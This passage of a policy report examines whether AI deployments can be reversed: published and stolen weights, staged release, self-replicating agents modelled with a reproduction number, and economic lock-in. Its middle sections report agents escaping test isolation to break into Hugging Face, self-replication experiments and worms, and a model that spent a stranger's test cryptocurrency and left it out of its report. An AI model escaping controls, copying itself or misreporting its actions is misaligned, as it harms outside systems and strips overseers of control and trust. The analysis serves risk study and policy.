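Whether publishing model weights is irreversible depends on the harm in question. If the harm comes from many people using a model, governments may be able to reverse part of it by acting against hosts and customers, although users who have built products on the model will resist. This may also work to some extent against agents that run on published weights, when they need rented computers. If one copy in the wrong hands is enough to cause the harm, controlling the rest of the market helps very little.

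### Whether old weights stop mattering

A published model becomes outdated even though its file doesn't change. Özcan and colleagues found that in July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Users move to newer models for most purposes, so a regrettable release may lose most of its users within a few years without a recall.

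The old model's dangerous abilities may also become less useful if defenders can counter them. A model that could find flaws in the software of 2026 is less useful to an attacker after people have repaired those flaws. Repairs take time, however, and some hospitals and factories run old software for decades.

Other abilities do not depend on this kind of contest. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its help would be just as useful ten years later unless medicine and public health had improved enough to make the weapon less effective. Amodei worries that biology strongly favours the attacker and that defences would take several years to build even in the best case. Old models also get cheaper to run as chips improve, so more people can use them, and better tools can make them more useful than they were at release.

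An open model usually becomes outdated because a more capable open model has appeared. The public then has more capability than before, so obsolescence doesn't restore the old state. It does help with defects specific to one model, such as a tendency to give bad medical advice, because they disappear from common use along with the model.

### Stolen weights and neglected models

Stolen weights are easier to contain than published ones. They do not immediately become public, and a foreign intelligence service that steals a model has a good reason to keep it to itself, since sharing it would give away its advantage. For a time there may be only one holder, whom the victim might identify. If the thief is an ordinary criminal in a cooperative country, the police might arrest them. Cloud companies can refuse to run a stolen model, and no honest business would want to build on it.

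On the other hand, the developer may not know about the theft, and even a thief who returns the file can keep a copy. The theft can still be prevented for a short period, because sending two terabytes out of a company's network unnoticed takes a while. A security team that interrupts the transfer halfway will probably leave the thief with a file that doesn't work. A theft can therefore be an overshoot as defined earlier, though one that lasts hours or days.

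In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. The effect was nearly the same as if Meta had published them itself.

The second case is a published model that hardly anyone has noticed. In comments that NTIA quotes, the software platform GitHub pointed out that most content on the internet is obscure by default and becomes widely available only when people find and share it. A developer who posts a model by mistake and soon removes it may therefore be able to take it back.

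A simple calculation suggests how long a developer has to withdraw published weights before someone keeps a permanent copy. Suppose, for illustration, that ten people an hour finish downloading the model and one in ten keeps a copy permanently, so that one lasting copy appears per hour on average. If the downloads are independent, the chance that no lasting copy exists is about 37 per cent after an hour and 5 per cent after three. With 10,000 downloads an hour, it falls to 5 per cent in about eleven seconds. The size of the file gives the developer some extra time, since nobody has a working copy until the first download finishes. After a widely announced release of a leading model, though, the opportunity to withdraw it would end almost as soon as the first downloads finished.

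### Safeguards that survive modification

Developers usually make a model safer by training it to refuse certain requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights. Some researchers are trying to develop safeguards that still work after other people modify the model. Amodei's post mentions recent research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, which he considers potentially promising for open-weight models. Modular training generally aims to confine a kind of knowledge to one part of the model, so that the developer can leave that part out of the published version. Someone who wanted the knowledge would then have to teach it to the model again, which should be much harder than removing its refusals.

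If such methods worked well, published models would be less dangerous, though publication would still be irreversible. The methods would probably work better on specialised knowledge, such as the details of particular pathogens, than on dangerous skills that overlap with useful ones. For example, a model that is good at repairing software needs to understand how software fails. Developers would also have to choose what to leave out before publication, and could not change that choice in copies that others already had. Amodei doesn't report how well the research has worked, and says that testing should settle whether anyone can reduce the risks of open models.

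### The dispute over open weights in 2026

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July turned a long-running disagreement over open weights into a political fight. The model approached the performance of the best American ones. Within days, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese laboratories that publish their weights. Dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed a letter asking the government not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign. According to an article in Lawfare, more than 230 other companies and organisations joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in signing.

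The two sides disagree less about bans than they appear to. Amodei wrote on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and other dangers before the release of any sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed. He also wanted tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. He rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Özcan and colleagues had already proposed a tiered system in which the openness of a release would depend on how well its developer had shown it to be safe.

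Opponents of licensing worry about delay and competition. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, called an AI regulator "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval and that the United States would be at a disadvantage against China, which would not accept the same constraints (Fortune, 2026). An essay in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow Chinese progress and would shift the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Most governments, universities and small companies can't afford to build a leading model and will adapt whichever open ones are available.

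Restrictions would also hinder research and professional work. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, lists regulated work, authorised security testing and the analysis of sensitive data among the legitimate uses of open models. The firm finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but thinks restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors.

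Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that it's unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and that any licensing system should include speech protections either way. American courts are particularly suspicious of rules that require official permission before publication. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models at all.

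A ban on models that are already public would be hard to enforce. The government would have to search private computers for files that are easy to hide, and the people it most wanted to stop would be the least likely to obey. A review before publication would be much easier to enforce, because only a small number of companies can afford to train a leading model and governments know who they are. It would also take place at the last point when a refusal could have its full effect.

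However, a national review covers only the companies within that nation's reach. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese government would need to take part. He believes this might be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons. Without global testing, a country can hold back its own model for six months, and another country may then publish a similar one. The delay may also do lasting damage to the model's developer if its customers have meanwhile settled on a competitor.

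### Export controls on weights

Existing controls on weights have had little practical effect on open models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that a rule issued by the Biden administration in January 2025 controlled the export of certain closed weights but excluded models whose weights were public. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026. Before rescinding it, the administration suspended a hosted model through a letter to a single company, which Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes as an escalation in the use of export controls. American controls have thus had their clearest effect on hosted models, whose release is easiest to reverse.

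On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies. According to The Straits Times, these include the core technology of models trained on "important data" that have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* also reports a threshold based on training computation and says that consultation was to run until 15 November. Beijing cites preventing misuse as one of its reasons, so Sacks's prediction that China would not adopt constraints now looks less certain. However, the draft concerns exports and does not amount to the safety testing that Amodei wants.

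China's proposed export controls may not stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. According to *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, in the state-run Global Times, a commerce ministry spokesperson said that technology already public through open-source releases would fall outside the controls, and that open-source development would qualify for automatic licences. The exemption is sensible, since the ministry could not recover technology that is already public, but it gives companies a reason to publish before a rule takes effect. The ministries may have foreseen this. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies have had to register since the day of the announcement, even for exports already under way.

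### Releasing in stages

A developer can offer a model as a hosted service first and publish its weights later, as a middle course between permanent secrecy and immediate publication. NTIA describes such staged releases as a way to allow time for safety research and for risks to become apparent before access widens. The hosted stage is reversible because the developer can still withdraw or correct the model, as Anthropic did with Fable, and decide not to publish the weights if users find a serious problem.

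Such a trial needs to last long enough to reveal the problem. Moonshot promised to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, eleven days after it released the model. NTIA quotes an estimate that substantial research into a model's effects on society usually takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. Competition discourages long trials, because a model whose weights are published after a year's delay may no longer interest anyone. Hosted use also can't reveal everything people will do with the weights once they can modify them.

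A developer can also give the weights only to researchers it has vetted. This lets outsiders study the model closely while keeping the number of copies small. Meta tried much the same arrangement with LLaMA, but the weights leaked.

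## Copied and self-sustaining AI agents

Once running, a capable enough AI agent could start copies of itself on other computers, whereas published weights have no effect until somebody runs them. If those copies did the same, their number could grow without anyone deciding to spread them.

### Who could stop the copies

People use the phrase "widely copied agents" for three different situations. In one, a developer runs thousands of copies on its own servers. OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on a famous unsolved problem about the flow of fluids, according to *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026). The developer can stop all the copies by ending the runs, if it notices that something is wrong.

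Users can also run agents on their own machines. *ClawWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw, a personal assistant whose code anyone can download, had more than 40,000 active copies by March 2026. OpenClaw's organising code runs on the user's device, but *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next big security threat* notes that a useful OpenClaw agent relied on hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each user can therefore switch off one agent, while a model provider can disable every agent that depends on it. If users connect the software to an open-weight model instead, only those users can stop the agents.

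In the remaining situation, agents find computing power, install copies of themselves and keep them running without the computer owners' consent. An owner could clean one machine and a cloud company could close an account, but nobody would have authority over the whole population. Anthropic stresses that fully autonomous self-replicating AI does not yet exist, according to *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

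### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. For agents, R is the average number of new copies each copy produces before it stops running.

Suppose ten copies of an agent are running, and each produces R successors on average and then stops. If R is 0.9, the next generation has nine copies on average, and the one after that has about eight. The total across all generations, including the original ten, averages 10 / (1 − 0.9), or 100. If R is 1.2, the generations grow on average to 12, 14, 17 and so on. The 20th has about 383 copies, and the 64th has more than a million.

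R depends on how often a copy tries to make another, how often it succeeds, and how long it runs before it fails or somebody shuts it down. If a copy makes one attempt a day and lasts ten days on average, R is 0.9 at a success rate of 9 per cent and 1.2 at 12 per cent. That three-percentage-point increase can turn an outbreak that ends after about a hundred copies into one that keeps growing. At a success rate of 12 per cent, defenders can lower R from 1.2 to 0.8 by cutting a copy's average life from ten days to a little under seven.

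If they do this when 383 copies are running, the expected number takes about 27 generations to fall below one, or about half a year at a week per generation. If they act after only five generations, when about 25 copies are running, it takes 15 generations. They also have to keep R down the whole time, because if it goes back to 1.2 when ten copies are left, growth starts again from ten.

If the defenders only get R down to 1, each copy produces one successor on average and the population stays at about 383. Random variation would eventually wipe it out, but this would typically take about a thousand generations if the number of successors varies as independent chance events usually do.

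If R does not depend on the number of copies, R = 1 is a reversible threshold for growth, because the number of copies grows above it and shrinks below it. Growth reverses as soon as R crosses 1, but the number of copies takes much longer to return to its old level. The outbreak is irreversible if nobody can push R below 1 and hold it there. Even after the last running copy is gone, anyone who still has the weights could start again.

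### Groups that grow only when they are large

Crawley and Tanaka show that cooperating agents could have an Allee effect, as thinly spread animals can, so that a small group dies out while a large one grows. In their model, the agents jointly try once per interval to gain more computing resources. A larger group is more likely to succeed because its members can search different possibilities and share what they find. Each success adds new agents in proportion to the group's size. The group also loses a fixed fraction of its agents in each interval, for instance because defenders detect them or their computing budget runs out.

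In one of their examples, a group of N agents succeeds with probability

p(N) = 1 − 0.9 × (N/16)^(−0.035)

A group breaks even, with additions equal to losses, when its probability of success is 20 per cent, so R is p(N) divided by 0.2. A group of 16 succeeds 10 per cent of the time, so R is 0.5 and the group dies out. Each doubling of the group reduces its chance of failure by only about 2.4 per cent, so a group needs about 463 agents to break even. By the same formula, a group of 10,000 succeeds about 28 per cent of the time and has an R of about 1.4, although its agents are individually no more capable than those in the group of 16.

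This model has hysteresis, so defences that would have prevented an outbreak may fail to end it. A group of 16 shrinks if defences put the break-even probability just above 10 per cent, but a group of 10,000 shrinks only if they put it above 28 per cent. Defenders could also end the outbreak by shutting down slightly more than 95 per cent of the 10,000 agents at once. Fewer than 463 would be left, and these would die out even if defences were not strengthened.

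Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy model and don't claim that any current population is near such a threshold. They assume that computing resources never run short and that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one. Either could be wrong, which would slow or stop the growth. Their criticism of current testing depends less on the exact numbers. OpenAI's published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks go up to only 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka recommend that laboratories gradually enlarge groups in controlled environments, measure how their abilities change, and repeat this for every new generation of models.

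### Tests of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divides self-replication into component skills. An agent has to obtain a model's weights and computing power, install a copy and keep it running. On 11 of the institute's 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

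The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and keeping access to them. The UK AI Security Institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete all the steps in sequence without being detected. If a model passed each of four stages 60 per cent of the time, for example, it would pass all four only about 13 per cent of the time. The tests are simplified, and some use simulated versions of outside services. According to the institute, a model that lacks one of the component skills probably can't replicate, but a model that has them all may still fail.

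Xudong Pan of Fudan University in Shanghai and his colleagues found that 11 of 32 models copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", according to ChinaTechNews' *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). An October review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), calls the evidence "speculative" and conflicting, because a 2025 study by Pan's group points weakly towards autonomous replication and the British tests point weakly against it. Neither study showed agents sustaining themselves through realistic obstacles.

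Newer experiments have connected more of the steps. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published by Palisade Research in May 2026, describes agents that broke into computers and set up working copies on them. The success rate had risen from about 6 to 81 per cent in a year, according to the website Live in the Future. But the researchers had told the agents to replicate, and every target had a weakness that a competent administrator would have fixed. The hosted models also installed another model's weights instead of their own.

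In June the CleverHans laboratory at the University of Toronto described an AI-driven computer worm, a program that spreads between machines by itself. According to Particle.news' *Researchers Show AI-Powered Worm That Adapts and Runs on Infected Machines*, in 15 trials on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, the worm spread to about 20 of them over seven days and produced up to seven generations of copies. It ran on the machines it had taken over. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* (Mogensen, 2026) reports that its makers say the prototype could help the world prepare for such malware. A test on 33 machines can show that the worm copies itself, but it gives little idea of R on the internet.

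In tests Anthropic published in October, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 set up a much smaller model on all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, and on seven in the other. However, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that GLM-5.2 is over a terabyte in size and ran on a separate server throughout. The models small enough to fit on household devices could not complete the process. In another experiment, 15 cheap television boxes ran a model together and produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second. At that speed, a text of about a thousand words takes nearly an hour.

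None of these experiments shows that agents would replicate without people wanting them to. As of its report, the UK institute had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. In a later simulated test, agents working on the same software without knowing of one another wrote self-replicating programs to attack their rivals within four hours, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other*. Those programs did not contain copies of the agents' models. But people could release replicating agents on purpose, and the threshold at R = 1 would be the same.

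### Agents outside their tests in 2026

The most serious known incident began on OpenAI's servers. In July 2026 its agents were taking a cybersecurity test that included many tasks none of its models had solved. Some agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and searched other companies' systems for the answers. About 700 agents were involved, according to court documents cited in *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, an article on the Czech site Centrum.cz.

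The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face then spent two weeks dealing with the consequences, according to the court documents.

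OpenAI learned of the attack after Hugging Face did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an alert flagged suspicious activity on 19 July and that investigators connected it with Hugging Face the next day. Meanwhile, the agents had returned to OpenAI's internal network and gained control of a research cluster. OpenAI began stopping the test runs and isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible. An internal team had noticed as early as late May that agents were communicating without permission and reaching the internet, but OpenAI did not recognise the significance in time.

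OpenAI already monitored its models' reasoning in much of its other work, but not in this test. It says the monitoring system it had in place by late August, after the incident, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Some of the agents refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing.

The agents still depended on runs that OpenAI had started, so there could be no more agents than runs, and the company could stop them once it understood what was happening. Even so, they cooperated for days and kept finding new ways into other systems. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had judged that combining several such abilities over long periods in real environments was "beyond current systems". The July incident suggests that this judgement is out of date for intrusion, but the agents involved were not self-sustaining.

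The incident led Anthropic to review its own tests. On 30 July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the tests had left them connected. After finding a fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no others as serious. This suggests that such cases are few, but Anthropic found the known cases only by looking back through its records.

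By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). In November California sued the company, alleging that it had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. No court has tested these allegations, and OpenAI disputes them. The suit also claims that OpenAI detected an escape on 20 September within minutes but the run continued for two more hours before people intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they couldn't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. By October, according to The Insider, it had a system that could stop a model in 35 seconds.

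### How long computer worms last

Ordinary computer worms give some idea of how long self-sustaining agents might last. Formosa Deportiva's *What are self-replicating AI worms, and why is Anthropic worried about them?* describes how the Morris worm of 1988 copied itself so quickly that many infected machines slowed to a stop. Administrators noticed it at once and removed most of it within days. Conficker, which began spreading through Windows computers in late 2008, caused much less visible trouble. Microsoft had already patched the flaw it used, and a group of companies cut off most of its makers' channels for sending it instructions. But about ten years later, security researchers still counted hundreds of thousands of infected machines.

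A worm can persist in this way because owners neglect some machines and others are reinfected after cleaning. Suppose R is 1.2 when almost every vulnerable machine is clean. As the worm spreads, more of its attempts reach machines that already have it, so R falls. Growth stops when about 17 per cent of the vulnerable machines are infected, because 1.2 × 0.83 is about 1. If owners keep cleaning machines without repairing the flaw, the worm stays at that level indefinitely.

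The WannaCry worm spread around the world in May 2017, then stopped in most places after a security researcher registered an internet address that the worm checked before running. An AI worm might have no such weakness. Anthropic's researchers warned that there would be "no centralized point to shut off" and that people should prepare for replicators that are "here to stay", according to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*. They based their estimate of how far an AI worm could spread on Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices at its peak. They called the estimate rough because it rested on one type of device and one past network. AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) quotes an outside computer scientist who cautions that nobody has independently verified the work.

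### Computing power, hosted models and defences

The most practical objection to fears of self-sustaining agents is that models are large and expensive to run. One expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* says the most powerful models could not feasibly replicate themselves now because they need so much computing power. Moving hundreds of gigabytes through a company's network would also attract attention. Anthropic's tests support this objection for now, but the researchers expect small models to reach the ability of GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026, and future household devices will probably have more computing power.

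Agents that had to pay for their computers would also need money. Stealing computing power reduces this need, as in the Toronto experiment, where each further copy cost the attacker nothing. An agent may also take money. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that ran out of funds for a programming task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. Test currency usually has no market value, so the case is better evidence of what an agent might try than of whether it could support itself.

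An agent that depends on a hosted model faces a much stronger obstacle, because the provider can stop it by refusing service, wherever its other software is running. Agents that run on open weights don't face this obstacle. According to CleverHans, the Toronto worm needs only an open-weight model that fits on a single graphics chip, so no AI company could stop it by refusing service.

Defenders can also lower R by patching software, detecting copies sooner and disconnecting infected machines, although televisions and other smart devices are patched less often than phones and laptops. Meanwhile, agents may become better at copying themselves. In one of Anthropic's tests, giving new copies the records of their predecessors raised their success rate from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent, according to 24 Chasa. If the success rate of complete replication attempts rose by the same proportion,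 an R of 0.8 would increase to between about 1.1 and 1.5.

Still, defenders have an easier task than a developer trying to recall published weights. They don't have to find every copy, because an outbreak dies out if each copy produces fewer than one successor on average (R below 1). The larger difficulty may be people who keep releasing new copies. If somebody releases one copy per generation, the population settles at about ten copies when R is 0.9 and two when R is 0.5.

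## Economic dependence on AI

A company can stop using an AI service by canceling the contract, without having to find hidden copies. But the cost of working without the service may prevent it from canceling, and that cost can keep growing long after the company adopts the service.

### How dependence forms

Suppose an insurance company starts using an AI service to process claims. At first its clerks check every claim, and the company could drop the service in an afternoon. Then the company connects it to the payment system, rewrites its procedures around the service and signs a three-year contract. It trains some clerks to handle unusual cases and stops replacing clerks who leave. After a few years it no longer has enough people to process claims the old way, and nobody has kept the old procedures up to date.

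Economists call the expense of moving from one arrangement to another a switching cost, and they call it lock-in when these costs keep a customer where it is. Switching costs can produce hysteresis. Suppose a company's clerks cost 100 a year, moving to AI costs 30 once, and the company wants to recover any one-off cost within three years. It will switch when the AI costs less than 90 a year. Going back would mean spending 60 on recruitment and training and paying the new clerks 10 per cent more than the old ones, so the company will return only if the AI costs more than 130 a year. If the driver is the yearly saving from AI compared with the original 100, the forward threshold is 10 and the return threshold is −30.

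If the AI costs between 90 and 130, a company that never switched to it will keep its clerks, while a company that did switch will keep the AI. The provider could therefore raise its price from 80 to 125 without losing the company that switched.

Other people also gain a stake in keeping the service running. Lenders who financed a data centre need its customers to keep paying, and pension funds may hold shares in the companies that built it. A government whose health service relies on an AI supplier has a reason to rescue that supplier if it fails, or to relax a rule that would hurt it. These groups can lobby, as companies did in July 2026 when they signed the letter against restrictions on open weights. Their warnings about the harm from stopping the service may well be accurate, which makes the warnings harder to overrule.

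### Suppliers, models and AI itself

A company can depend on one supplier, on one model, or on AI in general. To leave a supplier, it has to move its data, reconnect its software and perhaps pay to end a contract. To leave a model, it has to rewrite and retest instructions that staff adjusted to suit that model, even if the replacement comes from the same supplier. Both changes are inconvenient, but comparable services exist. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for nineteen days, customers could use its other models or go to a competitor. A company that depends on AI in general can turn only to people or older software, and it may no longer have either.

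Measures that reduce dependence on particular suppliers and models can increase dependence on AI in general. If the insurance company can replace any model within a day, it no longer needs to keep its clerks in case it loses one supplier. Its fallback is another AI service, which would also fail if a law or a shared security flaw took all the leading models out of use at once.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

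In August 2025, OpenAI unintentionally tested how dependent users were on a single model. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*) when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August. The programmer Willison (2025) noted that there was no transition period and that old conversations opened in the new model. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back. He admitted that the company had underestimated how much the features people liked in GPT-4o mattered to them (Thurrott, *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*). VentureBeat reported that GPT-4o returned only for paying users, with a promise of "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

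Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 13 per cent described reliance on GPT-4o for work or other practical purposes, and about 27 per cent described an emotional attachment to it. One creative professional called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Wu studied 61,846 posts up to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 28 per cent cited the lack of an equivalent, and 37 per cent cited trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship. Both studies cover only people who used the hashtag, and Lai's posts came from just 381 accounts. The studies show why the protesters wanted the model, but they can't show how many users depended on it.

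The reversal lasted six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. If that percentage counts free users, who couldn't select GPT-4o, the share among those who could was higher, but most people had evidently switched to other models.

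OpenAI could restore GPT-4o easily because it still had the weights and the servers. It had to keep an older model running for six months, but it has not said what that cost. The restored service was not quite the same, because from September the system could pass sensitive conversations to a different model whatever the user had selected. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that the retired models remain available through the API, the interface for software developers. But Wu points out that on 17 February OpenAI removed the version matching the later ChatGPT model from the API, leaving a fixed version from November 2024 as the most recent. A business that had built its work on the later version could no longer get it from anyone. The episode is weak evidence about dependence on AI as such, since the protesters were asking for one AI model instead of another.

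### Collingridge's dilemma

OpenAI learned how much some users relied on GPT-4o when it removed the model. The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), and by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow.

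A law-review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, explains that a technology's effects become evident only when people use it on a large scale and build it into their social and economic arrangements, and that this same process makes it hard to control. The insurance company's managers will learn how the AI handles a flood that produces 50,000 claims only when they rely on it during one, and by then most of the clerks may have gone.

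*The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) recommends decisions that people can reverse and correct, because they will often have to decide in ignorance. This advice is most useful when a reversible version of the step exists. A company can pay to keep some clerks working on ordinary claims. It is harder to see what equivalent step a government could take if all the country's companies adopt AI in the same two years.

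Governments can sometimes control a technology even after it is widely used. Chlorofluorocarbons had been in refrigerators and spray cans for decades when governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them, and the phase-out succeeded largely because manufacturers could develop substitutes. Widespread use makes control expensive, but whether an alternative exists may matter more. Some consequences can also be foreseen before a disaster. For example, a company without clerks can't process claims by hand.

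### Pilot early, commit late

A trial lets a firm learn about a technology before relying on it. Tewari (2026) uses real options theory in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* to work out when a trial is better than full adoption or waiting. In this theory, a firm that invests now gives up the value of being able to invest later.

The model has two dates. At the first, a firm can deploy AI fully, run a limited pilot, or wait. Its earnings in each period are its ability to use AI multiplied by the quality of the AI. Full deployment has a cost that the firm can't recover, but the firm starts earning at once and learns something from deploying. AI improves by the second date, but a system built around older AI captures only part of the improvement. Tewari calls a system "modular" if it captures a large part. A firm that waits sees how good AI has become and deploys only if that is profitable. A pilot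 costs a little and earns nothing directly, but it raises the firm's ability to use AI, and the firm can still decide not to deploy.

In Tewari's example, the firm's ability is 0.8, the quality of AI today is 1 and deployment costs 2. The pilot costs 0.12 and raises ability to 1.2, while deployment raises it to 1.0. The firm values later money at 95 per cent of money now. In the first case, the quality of AI will certainly be 1.8 at the second date.

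- Waiting is worth zero, because 0.8 × 1.8 is 1.44, which is less than the cost of deployment.
- The pilot is worth 0.95 × (1.2 × 1.8 − 2) − 0.12, or about 0.03.
- Full deployment, if the system captures a fifth of the improvement, is worth 0.8 − 2 + 0.95 × 1.0 × 1.16, or about −0.10.

If quality will instead be either 1.0 or 2.6 with equal probability, the average is still 1.8, so the value of full deployment does not change. The pilot's value rises to about 0.41, because the firm deploys if quality turns out to be 2.6 and otherwise loses only the cost of the pilot. Waiting is worth about 0.04.

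Faster progress can also be a reason to delay. In Tewari's own calculations, which allow a continuous range of outcomes, raising the expected quality from 1.8 to 2.4 raises the value of the pilot from 0.117 to 0.726. If the system captures a fifth of the improvement, the value of full deployment rises only from −0.098 to 0.016. If it captures nine-tenths, full deployment is worth 0.947 and is the best choice. Competition weakens the case for delay, since a firm that holds back may lose customers to one that doesn't. Tewari models competition only as a simple deduction from the value of waiting or piloting.

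Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI, and describes the numbers as illustrations, not estimates. In the model, deployment is irreversible because the money spent on it cannot be recovered. The model omits the possibility that a company will want to return to its old way of working, which is important for dependence. Including that possibility would lower the calculated value of full deployment and strengthen the case for a pilot.

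### When each firm's choice affects everyone

A pilot at one insurance company can't show what happens when every insurer stops training clerks. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) argues that firms overlook the loss of a shared ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. People maintain this adaptive capacity by exploring, which includes diagnosing faults, trying alternatives and correcting mistakes. In Battu's main case, AI does some of that work for them, so they explore less.

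With Battu's illustrative values, the capacity z, which runs from 0 to 1, changes according to

dz/dt = 4s·z²(1 − z) − (1 − s)·z, with s = 0.85 − 0.6a

Here a is how intensively people use AI, from 0 to 1, and s is how much they explore. The first term is growth through exploration, which is faster when people have some capacity to build on, and the second is decay. Without AI, capacity settles at about 0.95, and at half intensity at about 0.71. Above an intensity of about 0.58, capacity has no positive steady state and declines towards zero. This is a fold, and it produces hysteresis as in the cubic equation. If people give up AI entirely, capacity recovers unless it has already fallen below about 0.05. If they only cut back to half intensity, it recovers only from above about 0.29.

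Battu then compares the best level of AI use for a private user with the best level for society. Both depend on the current benefit of AI and the future value of capacity, but capacity is worth more to society, partly because experienced staff train beginners who later work elsewhere. Private users increase their AI use until the benefit of a little more equals what the lost capacity is worth to them. Because that capacity is worth more to society, the best level of use for society is lower.

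The best intensity for a private user can be much higher than the best intensity for society. Battu's example gives capacity a weight of 0.035 for the private user and 0.58 for society. The example's functions imply that the best intensity for society is about 0.47, which is below the collapse point, while the private user does best at full intensity. Moving from 0.47 to full intensity raises the private value from about 0.89 to 1.04 but lowers the social value from about 1.20 to 1.04, because capacity disappears.

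This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed weights. Society plausibly values adaptive capacity more than an individual firm does, but nobody has measured how much more, and Battu did not fit the model to data. The result also requires AI to replace exploration. An AI system that asked users for a diagnosis before offering its own might increase exploration, and by the same reasoning firms would then adopt too little of it. Tewari's model, in which a firm may sensibly delay adoption, is compatible with Battu's, because a firm can wait for its own reasons and still ignore the shared loss when it adopts.

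### Use and dependence

Usage figures alone can't show how dependent an economy is on AI. The roughly 700 million weekly users at the start of 2026 could include both someone who asks for recipes and a company that couldn't pay its suppliers without AI.

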